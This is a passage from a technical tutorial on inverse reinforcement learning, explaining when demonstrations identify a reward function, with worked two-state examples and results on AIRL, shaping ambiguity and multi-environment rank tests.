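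The delivery robot's yard fails the test even though every trip is short. The robot never returns to the start, so we could add any number to the reward there without affecting its choices.

The method also requires the reward to stay constant over time. If the reward can differ at each step, the ambiguity grows to one free number for every state at every decision, including the last. The observer needs to know the deadline and the reward for the final state, and must see enough complete runs to estimate a separate policy for each step. Cutting a long recording into short pieces doesn't help, because the demonstrator needs to have been planning for the deadline. The drivers in Milton Keynes, for example, were not planning to stop at the end of each 15-metre trajectory.

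## How the choice of reward model changes the ambiguity

A training method can return only rewards that its model can represent, which together form its reward class. The ambiguity that remains is among the rewards in this class that fit the demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the true reward and all its shaped versions fit. A small reward class may contain only one of these or none, while the class of all functions of the state and action contains them all.

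In the two-state world used earlier, the demonstrator chooses the action that leads to B 62 per cent of the time in both states, so the log-odds of choosing B are 0.5. We assume that we know this policy exactly, along with the dynamics, the discount factor of 0.5 and the noise level λ = 1. If the reward depends only on the state, V(B) − V(A) equals r(B) − r(A), because the demonstrator can move to A or B from either state. The discount factor halves this difference, so the log-odds are (r(B) − r(A))/2, and B's reward must be 1 higher than A's.

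| Reward class | Unknown numbers | What the policy tells us |
|---|---|---|
| A weight w on "being in B" | 1 | w = 1 |
| Any function of the state | 2 | r(B) = r(A) + 1 |
| Any function of the state and the action | 4 | The reward up to potential shaping, with two numbers free |

The single weight can't change A's reward, so it can't add a constant to every reward. If we did not know λ, we would learn only the ratio w/λ.

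Even when the best weight is unique, the reward can be wrong. If the designer instead supplies a feature that is 1 when the agent enters B, −1 when it leaves B and 0 otherwise, the best weight is again exactly 1 and the fit is again perfect. But this gives the shaped reward that led the agent to A after the two actions swapped effects. The designer cannot tell from the demonstrations which feature to use.

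### The size of the class

Nonlinearity does not cause the ambiguity. A linear reward with one feature for each state-action pair can represent all four numbers in the last row of the table, so it is just as ambiguous as a large network. A reward of w³ for being in B is nonlinear in w, but the policy still determines it exactly.

Adding a single feature can create the ambiguity. If the designer supplies both "being in B", with weight w₁, and "entering minus leaving B", with weight w₂, the log-odds of choosing B are (w₁ + w₂)/2. Any two weights that add to 1 fit perfectly, including 100 and −99.

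Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this for linear rewards in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two sets of weights give the same behaviour exactly when their rewards differ by potential shaping, apart from situations the agent can never reach. The training objective is flat along the line between two such sets, and its flat directions are the same at every setting of the weights. A designer can therefore find these directions before collecting demonstrations, for instance by setting all the weights to zero and calculating how much each feature favours each action when the agent acts at random. In the two-state world, both features then favour the action that leads to B by 0.5, so moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

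Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also observe that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. However, the true reward may no longer be representable with those features.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Many flexible models, including GPIRL and Wulfmeier and colleagues' networks, give each state one reward regardless of the action. This removes most of the ambiguity. A shaped version of a state-only reward is

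r(s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

and the last term usually depends on the action. The shaped reward is state-only too only if, in every state, the expected value of v at the next state is the same for every action. A constant v always meets this condition. Cao and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when no other v does.

For deterministic dynamics, one can test this on a map. Two states are linked if the agent can choose to go to either from a single state, which may be one of the two, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked.

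The delivery robot's yard fails this test. At the start, the robot can choose between the top left cell and the middle muddy cell, but no choice connects these two with the rest of the yard. Every trip passes through exactly one of them, so adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the robot's choices. The trips show how much worse mud is than dry ground at each stage, but not how the rewards at one stage compare with those at the next.

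A large grid can also leave the reward ambiguous. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard and the agent must move to a neighbouring cell at every step, it alternates between black and white squares. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1/γ from that of every white square then leaves its behaviour unchanged. Letting the agent stay put removes this ambiguity, because it can then choose whether its next square is black or white.

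When the dynamics are random, Cao and colleagues require each state to have as many independent actions as there are possible next states, in addition to requiring that the states be linked. Links alone are not enough because a single action that can lead anywhere links all the states but leaves the agent no choices for us to observe. Fu and colleagues had earlier given a similar condition, but they did not state precisely how the actions enter it, and on some readings it is too weak.

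These results reconcile Levine and colleagues' claim that a complete stochastic policy uniquely determines the reward with Cao and colleagues' theorem, which leaves one free number per state. The theorem covers rewards that depend on the state and the action, while GPIRL's reward depends only on features of the state. On the objectworld grid, a state-only reward has 1,024 unknown numbers, and the policy supplies 4,096. The agent can stay put or step to any neighbour, and its five actions have independent effects despite the random moves, so the policy determines the reward up to a constant. Levine and colleagues' claim is therefore nearly right for their own tests, but it would be false in the yard.

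Some parts of a state-only reward cannot be inferred from behaviour because they depend on things the agent cannot influence. Suppose a robot's state includes the weather, which changes in the same way whatever the robot does. Adding any function of the weather to the reward would not change the robot's choices. Its behaviour may show that it dislikes mud more in the rain, but cannot show whether it dislikes rain itself. Rolland and colleagues prove that watching more demonstrators doesn't help, even if the weather follows different patterns in their environments.

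Another advantage of a state-only class is that it can be tested against data. In the two-state world, every state-only reward predicts the same probability of choosing B whether the demonstrator is in A or B. If the demonstrator's two probabilities differ, no state-only reward fits. A class of rewards that may also depend on the action can fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so a good fit is no evidence that the model is right.

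### How a Gaussian process chooses

When several rewards in the class fit the data equally well, the choice between them depends on something else, which for a GP is the prior. Suppose a GP gives a reward to each of the four state-action pairs in the two-state world, with a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and we have unlimited demonstrations. Every shaped version of the true reward has the same likelihood, so the most probable version is the one with the smallest GP penalty. Which version that is depends on how strongly the kernel correlates the rewards of the two actions in a state.

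| Correlation between actions | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Best behaviour after the actions swap effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 | Go to A and stay |
| 0.9 | −0.46 | −0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | Go to B and stay |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Go to B and stay |

With a correlation of 0, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared rewards. This sum is 0.2 for the top row and 1 for the bottom row, so the GP favours the top row, although the bottom row is the true reward minus a constant. A correlation of 0.9 is enough to get the right behaviour after the swap. More demonstrations would not change these numbers.

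Choosing a kernel therefore means assuming something about the demonstrator's motives as well as about the reward's smoothness. GPIRL returns only the most probable reward, which doesn't show the remaining ambiguity. A full posterior would at least show that ambiguity, because its spread would stay as wide as the prior's in the directions that the demonstrations leave undetermined, however many we collected.

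If GPIRL received the action as an extra feature, its penalty on feature weights would probably lead it to ignore the action, since a reward that doesn't depend on the action already fits the demonstrations. Levine and colleagues wanted rewards with this kind of structure. They argued that maximising the likelihood directly, with a separate reward for each state, was unlikely to give a reward that carries over to new environments.

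### How a neural network chooses

A plain network has no explicit prior over rewards, so which of the rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well it learns depends on its starting weights, weight decay and optimiser. The simplest example is a reward table with one adjustable number for each state-action pair. Adding a shaping term never changes the likelihood, so the gradient has no component in the shaping directions, and gradient ascent preserves whatever shaping term the starting values contain.

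These are three training runs on the same unlimited data. The rewards are in the order A stay, A move, B stay, B move.

| Starting rewards | Final rewards | Best behaviour after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.3, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 | Go to A and stay |
| −0.2, −0.6, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Go to B and stay |
| 0.2, 0.6, −0.2, −0.6 | −0.1, 0.7, 0.1, −0.7 | Go to A and stay |

All three runs have the same log-likelihood at every step, so no measurement on the training data can distinguish them. A small amount of weight decay would lead all of them to the rewards in the top row, the same ones that the GP with uncorrelated actions produced. All three runs would then have the same reward, and it would fail after the swap. Similar rewards across several random seeds therefore show that training is stable, but not that the reward is right.

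In a neural network, states and actions share weights, so an update can also move the reward in the shaping directions. The Adam optimiser can do this even with a tabular reward, because it scales the step for each weight separately. The learned reward then depends on the architecture and the optimiser in ways that are hard to predict.

A direct test would keep the demonstrations fixed, change only the starting weights, and compare the learned rewards after removing the shaping term that best explains their differences. Levine and colleagues ran each test eight times, but on a different random map each time, so their repeats don't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

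The danger is greatest for networks that take both the state and the action as input, such as a single-step discriminator or a Q-function used to calculate the reward. Adversarial IRL can avoid much of it by using a reward network that takes only the state as input.

### States without demonstrations

Shaping is the only ambiguity if the demonstrator can reach every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that otherwise the reward can also change freely in any situation that has probability zero under the demonstrator's policy. A soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability, so no behaviour could produce these situations. An example is standing in a courtyard behind a locked gate. The likelihood doesn't depend on the courtyard's reward, so if someone later opens the gate, the robot has to rely on how its reward model extrapolates.

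A linear reward applies its usual weights, so mud in the courtyard lowers the reward as much as mud elsewhere. A GP does something similar if the courtyard's features resemble familiar ones, but for unfamiliar features its prediction returns to the prior mean of zero. If every familiar cell has a reward of −1, an unknown cell with a predicted reward of 0 looks attractive, so returning to the prior mean is not always cautious. The output of a network made of max(0, x) units eventually follows a straight line beyond its data. If the learned reward rises by 0.1 per metre at the edge of the data and keeps rising at that rate, it is 5 higher after another 50 metres.

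States that the demonstrator could have reached but didn't differ because avoiding them is evidence about their reward. Suppose the delivery robot had never made its one trip through both muddy cells. With a single weight for mud, the best-fitting weight would still be finite, because the robot would still have crossed the middle muddy cell once. If the right-hand muddy cell had its own reward, the likelihood would keep rising however far that reward fell. A GP prior or weight decay would keep the estimate finite, but nine trips are not enough to determine whether −3 or −300 is closer to the truth.

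Even a large number of demonstrations may not show how much worse a bad action is than the best one. A soft-optimal agent picks an action that is worse by 10 at most once in about 22,000 choices. Until we have seen the agent make such a choice several times, our estimate of the loss comes mainly from the reward model.

### Wrong models of the demonstrator

So far the demonstrator has behaved as the method assumes. Now suppose it still wants to be in B, but in 40 per cent of steps it fails to react and stays where it is. It moves from A to B only 37 per cent of the time and stays in B 77 per cent of the time. An observer who does not know about the lapses treats these figures as a soft-optimal policy.

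With a state-only reward, the observer's model must predict the same probability of choosing B in both states. The best fit is 62 per cent, the overall share of steps that end in B, and this gives B a reward 1 higher than A's. This difference is correct, even though the predicted probability is visibly wrong in both states.

A reward that may depend on the action fits both probabilities perfectly. For cases in which no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, so that the reward depends on the action as little as possible. Here, this makes B's reward 0.57 higher than A's and gives every move a penalty of 0.87. For an agent in A, going to B and staying there is then worth about −0.3, compared with 0 for staying in A, so the agent never goes to B. This happens because the reward class was large enough to represent the lapses as a penalty for moving. Shaping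 is not the cause, since every shaped version of this reward has the same optimal policy.

The example favours the small class. But a demonstrator who really disliked moving could behave in exactly the same way, and then the flexible reward would be right, not the state-only one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved several impossibility results for learning a demonstrator's weaknesses and reward together. As Skalse and Abate summarise them, degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that selects the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model. For example, the original demonstrator in the two-state world might want to be in B and usually choose well, want to avoid B and usually choose badly, or want nothing and pick B 62 per cent of the time. All three explanations fit perfectly, and the last is arguably the simplest. We reject it because we already believe, independently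 of the demonstrations, that people have goals and pursue them fairly competently.

Later researchers have tried to supply such assumptions or learn them separately. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties. Others have built known human tendencies, such as overvaluing immediate rewards or avoiding risk, into the model. Chan and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the reward, and that making the model more accurate reduces them. This improvement comes from outside knowledge about people, so it is consistent with the impossibility results.

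Skalse and Abate themselves prove more pessimistic results about small errors. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. At about 0.5, the rewards are nearly unrelated. However small the observer's error about the discount factor or the dynamics, there are always cases in which the inferred reward is about 0.5 or more from the true one. For the discount factor, this happens because rewards that are equivalent under the assumed factor can rank policies in opposite orders under the true one. The same problem arises when someone uses a learned reward with a new discount factor.

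Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy. A reward of 0.001 for being in B makes the two-state demonstrator choose B 50.01 per cent of the time, and a reward of −0.001 makes it 49.99 per cent, so opposite rewards produce almost the same policy. They acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards this close to zero, which are unlikely in practice.

The theorem about discount factors relies on a large reward class, and a smaller one can avoid the worst of it. Suppose the true reward r depends only on the state, the demonstrator discounts with γ, and the observer assumes γ′. We can work out the inferred reward by putting v = (γ/γ′)V into Cao and colleagues' formula, where V is the demonstrator's true soft value function. The terms that depend on the action cancel, which leaves

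r′(s) = r(s) + (γ/γ′ − 1)V(s)

This state-only reward fits the behaviour perfectly. If the dynamics pass the test for state-only rewards, it is the only state-only reward that does so, up to a constant. The error now shrinks to zero as γ′ approaches γ. In the two-state world, an observer who assumes γ′ = 0.9 when γ = 0.5 infers a reward of 0.56 for B instead of 1, and an agent maximising the inferred reward still goes to B.

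The error can be large when the demonstrator plans far ahead, because values are then much larger than single rewards. If the true discount factor is 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.9, the inferred reward includes an extra 10 per cent of each state's value. That value can be 100 times the reward of a single step, so the extra term may be ten times larger than the reward itself. The observer would then mistake states that lead to reward for states that are rewarding in themselves, and could not detect the mistake from the fit, which would still be perfect.

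## Separating the reward from the environment's dynamics

A state-only reward removes most of the ambiguity, but the single-step discriminator described earlier cannot learn one. Its function f(s,a) learns the log-probabilities of the demonstrator's actions. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, these equal the advantage Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how good an action is compared with the state's soft value. In the two-state world, these log-probabilities lead an agent to A after the two actions swap effects.

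To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts in adversarial IRL (AIRL):

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward and h is a second learned function that can take up any potential shaping. The discriminator still pushes f towards the advantage, which gives four equations in the two-state world:

| Transition | Advantage | AIRL's expression for it |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | −0.97 | g(A) − 0.5h(A) |
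| A to B | −0.47 | g(A) + 0.5h(B) − h(A) |
| B to A | −0.97 | g(B) + 0.5h(A) − h(B) |
| B to B | −0.47 | g(B) − 0.5h(B) |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives h(B) − h(A) = 1. Subtracting the first row from the last then gives g(B) − g(A) = 1, the true difference in reward. For a new environment, we keep g, discard h and solve the new decision problem. After the swap, the agent still goes to B.

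### The training loop

AIRL starts with a set of demonstrations, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator, then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Train g and h together by logistic regression, so that D = exp f/(exp f + π(a|s)) is high for demonstrated transitions and low for the policy's.
3. Calculate log D − log(1 − D) for the policy's transitions, which works out as f − log π(a|s).
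4. Improve the policy with this number as its reward, using any reinforcement learning algorithm.

Along a trajectory, the discounted h terms cancel except for −h at the starting state. The policy therefore learns to maximize the discounted sum of g plus an entropy bonus from −log π. Including h helps the discriminator fit the advantage without changing which policy is best.

A reward trained only against the latest policy can lose what it learned from earlier ones. For example, once the policy stops walking into a wall, no new samples show that doing so is bad. Fu and colleagues partly address this by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations.

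### What the theorems guarantee

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. In their first theorem, they assume that the true reward depends only on the state and that the dynamics satisfy a "decomposability condition". Under these assumptions, if IRL finds a state-only reward that gives the optimal policy in the training environment, this reward equals the true one plus a constant and is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

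Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the task never ends. In the yard, the dry route takes five moves and the muddy route three, with values of 5.90 and 5.58. Subtracting 1 from the reward in every cell before the depot changes these values to 1.81 and 2.87, so the robot would choose the muddy route instead.

A second theorem supports leaving actions out of the reward. It states that if the true reward is state-only, any reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only too. The action must not matter because, in an environment where all actions have the same effect, a demonstrator with a state-only reward would choose among them at random, but a reward that depended on the action would favour some of them. The theorem is too strong, however, because it also rules out rewards that depend on the next state. AIRL's f depends on the next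 state, but it has the same optimal policy as g under any dynamics because the h terms cancel.

The third result concerns AIRL itself, and adds the assumption that transitions are deterministic. If the discriminator reaches its optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the soft value function V plus a constant. The proof writes the advantage as r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) and sets it equal to f. Rearranging gives

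γ(h(s′) − V(s′)) = r(s) − g(s) + h(s) − V(s)

The right-hand side depends only on s, so h − V must be the same at every state that can follow s.

Decomposability, the requirement from the previous section that all states be linked, extends this equality to the whole environment. The two-state world is decomposable because both A and B can follow A.

A hub with two rooms does not satisfy this condition if the robot must go from the hub to a room and then straight back. The rooms are linked to each other but not to the hub. Suppose the true rewards are 1 in the first room, −1 in the second and 0 at the hub, with γ = 0.9. Lowering both g and h by 2 in each room, and raising g by 1.8 at the hub, leaves f unchanged for every transition. AIRL could therefore return rewards of −1 in the first room, −3 in the second and 1.8 at the hub. If the robot could later stay put, these rewards would make it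 wait at the hub instead of in the first room. Letting it wait at the hub during the demonstrations would link all three states and rule this reward out.

### Rewards in changed environments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random MDPs with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for any action taken in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered this reward. When g could also depend on the action, it learned a shaped advantage instead. They then drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The state-only reward led to a policy as good as the true reward's, while the state-action reward led to one only slightly better than acting at random.

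Two harder tests used simulated bodies with continuous movements. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, going around a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other learned rewards favored the old path, which was now blocked. Retraining on rewards from the whole-trajectory discriminator scored −40.2 when the reward could depend on the action and −41.8 when it depended only on the state. Running GAIL's old policy in the new maze without retraining scored −29.9, better than either.

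In the second test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. A policy trained on AIRL's reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled with the hind legs. These are the average scores over five runs:

| What controlled the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy, true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy, AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
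| New policy, state-only reward from whole trajectories | −43.4 |
| New policy, state-action reward from whole trajectories | −44.8 |
| GAIL's old policy | −58.8 |

AIRL was the only method that made the ant move forwards, but training on its learned reward produced about two fifths of the score that the same learning algorithm achieved with the true reward.

In these continuous tasks, g was a linear function and only h was a neural network. The results are good evidence for separating shaping from reward, but they don't show that a flexible reward network would transfer as well. Such a network can have isolated false peaks in places the demonstrator never visited, which a linear g cannot have.

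### Imitation in the original environment

The imitation tests used 50 demonstrations and did not change the environment. Because the reward did not have to transfer, the main version of AIRL in these tests let g depend on the action.

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
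| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Whole-trajectory discriminator | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |

AIRL and GAIL did about equally well, so learning a reward did not make imitation noticeably worse. Making the reward depend only on the state lowered scores, especially for the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, whose score it halved.

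### When the assumptions fail

One likely reason for the half-cheetah result is that the true reward depends on the action, since the standard version of this task penalises large motor commands. Suppose moving between A and B in the two-state world carries a penalty of 0.5. The soft-optimal demonstrator then moves from A to B 52 per cent of the time and stays in B 74 per cent of the time. h(B) − h(A) would have to be 0.14 to fit the first figure and 2.14 to fit the second. No choice of g and h fits both, so AIRL gets the behaviour wrong as well as the reward. Letting g depend on the action restores the fit, but g can then absorb the shaping again, as it did in the random MDPs.

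*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) also notes that AIRL assumes the true reward depends only on the state. It proposes training several discriminators to learn a reward that works under different dynamics.

Random transitions cause a different problem. Suppose there is no penalty for moving, but each action in the two-state world has the opposite effect 30 per cent of the time. The demonstrator then chooses the action aimed at B 55 per cent of the time. It can get from A to B by choosing that action, which has an advantage of −0.60, or by choosing the other action, which has an advantage of −0.80, and having its effect reversed. But f depends only on the two states, so it must have the same value in both cases. Training produces a compromise that makes B look less valuable than it is, although still better than A.

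Fu and colleagues describe f in random environments as an estimate of the advantage from a single sampled next state. Their tests on random MDPs show that AIRL can still work in such environments, although the exact-recovery theorem does not apply. Replacing h(s′) with its average over the possible next states would remove the mismatch, but this requires known dynamics, and AIRL's main attraction is that it works without them.

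The theorems also assume perfect training, which is least realistic in the states that matter most for transfer. In the maze, the test route ran along the side that the demonstrator had avoided. Demonstrations contain almost no transitions there, and the policy visits that side less often as it learns to imitate the demonstrator. The learned reward on that side therefore depends mainly on the policy's early samples and on how g extrapolates.

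### Later tests of transfer

Later results suggest that transfer also depends on the algorithm that trains the policy. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) cite three papers from 2020 and 2022 that reported poor transfer with AIRL. Those papers used soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses data from earlier policies and adds an entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which collects fresh data for each update.

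They ran five transfer tests: three between different mazes, one with the disabled ant and one with an ant whose legs were twice as long. Training the reward with PPO and the new policy with SAC worked well in all five, with results close to those from training on the true reward. Rewards trained with SAC transferred poorly. Yet SAC learned faster than PPO and scored better in four imitation tasks without transfer, so good imitation is weak evidence that a reward will transfer.

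Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to SAC's entropy bonus, which they say leaves a term from the old policy in the reward. Their proof assumes that the demonstrator is optimal in the ordinary sense while the learner is soft-optimal. If both are soft-optimal, as AIRL's theory assumes, the term cancels. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, instead attributes the poor transfer to the variance of importance weights that correct for old data. But SAC doesn't normally use such weights. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of algorithm matters, but the reason is still unclear.

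Both papers also propose replacing decomposability with a condition on the matrix P of transition probabilities between states, averaged over the demonstrator's actions. The condition is that P − I has rank n − 1, where n is the number of states and I is the identity matrix. Their argument is for a discount factor approaching 1.

This condition does not guarantee that the reward is identifiable. Cao and colleagues' single-action environment, discussed in the previous section, satisfies it even though nothing about the reward can be inferred from behaviour there. Averaging over actions removes the comparisons between actions that IRL relies on.

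The condition is not necessary either. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the agent moves from the middle state to any of the three with equal probability and can never leave the outer two. The rank is 1 instead of 2, and they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. But if the agent chooses among the three moves, its choices reveal the differences between the three states' values. Each outer state's value comes from receiving the same reward forever, so these differences determine all three rewards up to a constant.

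The follow-up proves that large random transition matrices almost always meet the rank condition, and checks this in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states. In these matrices, nearly any state can follow any other, whereas one step in a maze leads only to a neighbouring cell. An extension of the proof allows for a limited number of obstacles. However, the reward may still be ambiguous even when a matrix meets the condition.

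### Separate rewards for parts of a task

*oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to tasks with several stages, such as pushing a block aside and then walking to a goal. It divides the policy into "options", which are smaller policies with their own rules for when to stop, and learns a separate reward for each. The table gives average scores after a change of body or layout:

| | Long-legged ant | Ant with one short leg | Path through lava | Long-legged ant pushing a block |
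|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −11.6 | 134.3 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Two options | 4.7 | 122.6 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Four options | −1.7 | 167.1 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 142.9 | 335.4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Options helped most when the ant had to push a block. However, these scores come from running the old policies in the new environments without retraining them on the learned rewards, so they show that policies with options adapt better, but not whether the rewards transfer.

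The theory guarantees that each option's learned reward matches the true one only up to a constant, which can differ between options. If one option's reward is 0.5 too high at every step, a newly trained agent has an incentive to stay in that option after its part of the task is done.

### Small changes in the dynamics

A reward may not need to work under all possible dynamics. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for a reward learned from one demonstrator to transfer to nearby dynamics. For transfer to any dynamics, it requires demonstrations from at least two sufficiently different environments. Earlier guarantees assumed that the observer knew the demonstrator's policy completely, which is impossible with finitely many demonstrations. Skalse and Abate's result that even a tiny change in the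 dynamics can ruin a learned reward still holds in the worst case, so guaranteeing transfer to nearby dynamics requires further assumptions about the problem.

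## Identifying the reward with more environments or known reward values

In the two-state world, the shaped reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly and fails only after the two actions swap effects. We could reject that reward if we could also watch the demonstrator after the swap. The probability that a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses the action leading to B would then be 18 per cent under the shaped reward, but still 62 per cent under the true reward. A second environment can therefore provide information that no amount of data from the first one can. Economists usually prefer the alternative of learning some of the reward values from another source.

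### Two policies for one reward

A soft-optimal policy determines the reward once we know the value function v, through the formula r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Suppose two demonstrators pursue the same reward with different discount factors, different dynamics or both. The formula must give the same reward for each of them, so for every state and action

log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

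The only unknowns here are the values v₁ and v₂, which enter linearly. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns.

In the two-state world, let the second demonstrator have the same dynamics but a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5. It cares more about the future, so it chooses the action that leads to B 71 per cent of the time. The log-odds of choosing B are 0.5 for the first demonstrator and 0.9 for the second. Write d₁ and d₂ for the value of B minus the value of A for each of them. Subtracting the equation for staying in A from the equations for moving to B and for staying in B gives

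0.5 − 0.5d₁ = 0.9 − 0.9d₂

0.5 + 0.5d₁ = 0.9 + 0.1d₂

The only solution is d₁ = d₂ = 1. With these values, the formula gives rewards in B that are both exactly 1 higher than both rewards in A. This matches the true reward up to a constant, and we did not have to assume that the reward ignores the action.

To state when this works in general, Cao and colleagues consider two functions of the state, w₁ and w₂, that satisfy

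w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for every state and action

They call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the two sides can be equal only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. Each side is a shaping term, so under this condition, adding anything but a constant to the reward changes behaviour in at least one of the environments. They prove in Theorem 2 that, for such a pair, either the two policies determine the reward up to a constant or no single reward fits both.

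The second outcome can expose a wrong model of the demonstrator. For example, the demonstrator who wants to be in B fails to react in 40 per cent of steps, and with one policy we could not tell these lapses from a dislike of moving. If we add the log-odds of staying in A to the log-odds of staying in B, the unknown values cancel, and a real dislike of moving gives the same total at every discount factor. The lapses give totals of 1.75 with a discount factor of 0.5 and 1.86 with 0.9, so no reward fits both. This difference is so small that we would need about 7,000 observations of each state at each discount factor for it to reach twice its standard error.

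### The rank test

Rolland and colleagues point out that the value-distinguishing condition is hard to check as stated, and give an equivalent test that a computer can run. It puts the coefficients of the unknown values in a matrix, with one row for each state and action. This is the matrix for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 (changing the signs of the last two columns makes no difference to the test):

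| | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A, move | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, move | −0.5 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, where rank is the number of linearly independent rows. Here the two "stay" rows have the same sum as the two "move" rows, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3 = 2 × 2 − 1 and the reward is identifiable up to a constant. With three demonstrators, the required rank is 3n − 1.

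The test needs only the dynamics and the discount factors, so we can run it before collecting any demonstrations. If only the discount factor differs, the test reduces to the condition under which one demonstrator identifies a state-only reward. The delivery robot's yard does not meet that condition, so watching a patient robot and an impatient one there would not be enough to identify the reward.

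Rolland and colleagues' matrices passed the test for all 100 random seeds with 18 states and five actions. The matrices for a grid of 100 cells also passed, either with two levels of random movement or with two discount factors. In an earlier experiment, Cao and colleagues used a random MDP with ten states and five actions. They fitted a table of rewards to the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95, from six starting points. The fitted policies were almost perfect, but the rewards were wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the fits consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about ten times smaller than before. Exact policies, random dynamics and very different discount factors all make this an easy case.

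Real demonstrators who differ only in patience or surroundings are harder to find. Two people may want different things, or one may be more careless. Suppose the demonstrator with the discount factor of 0.9 has a noise level λ of 2, while we assume 1. This demonstrator chooses B 61 per cent of the time, and the equations give d₁ = d₂ = −0.125. Because the equations have an exact solution, we get no sign that our assumed noise level is wrong. But after the actions swap effects, an agent maximising the recovered reward goes to A. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one demonstrator adapt to a changing environment, as investors do when markets change. This makes it more plausible that the reward is the same in each environment, provided that the changes don't also affect what the person wants.

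### Nearly singular equations

Passing the rank test guarantees an answer from perfect data, but small errors in the data can still make the answer badly wrong. Subtracting the two equations for the two-state world shows that d₁ and d₂ both equal the difference in log-odds divided by the difference in discount factors. If the discount factors are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies any error in the log-odds difference.

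The table shows the estimated value difference between B and A when our estimate of the second demonstrator's probability of choosing B is off by one percentage point in both states. An error of this size is typical with about 2,300 observed choices per state.

| Second discount factor | One point too low | Exact | One point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 0.51 | −3.2 | 1 | 5.3 |

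Both pairs of discount factors pass the rank test, but with 0.51 we could easily conclude that the demonstrator values A more than B. The difference between the discount factors in that pair is 40 times smaller, so the same precision takes about 1,600 times as many observations.

Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and the smallest is always zero here because of the constant. The ratio is about 7.5 for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and about 250 for 0.5 and 0.51.

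Errors in the dynamics can mislead the test itself. Small random errors turn almost any singular matrix into one with a higher rank, so an environment that fails the test can appear to pass it. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true matrix passes if the second smallest singular value of the estimated one is greater than

ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂)

where ε bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix. In the two-state world, this allows an ε of about 0.18 with the second discount factor at 0.9, but only about 0.009 at 0.51. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many observed transitions.

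### Choosing the environments

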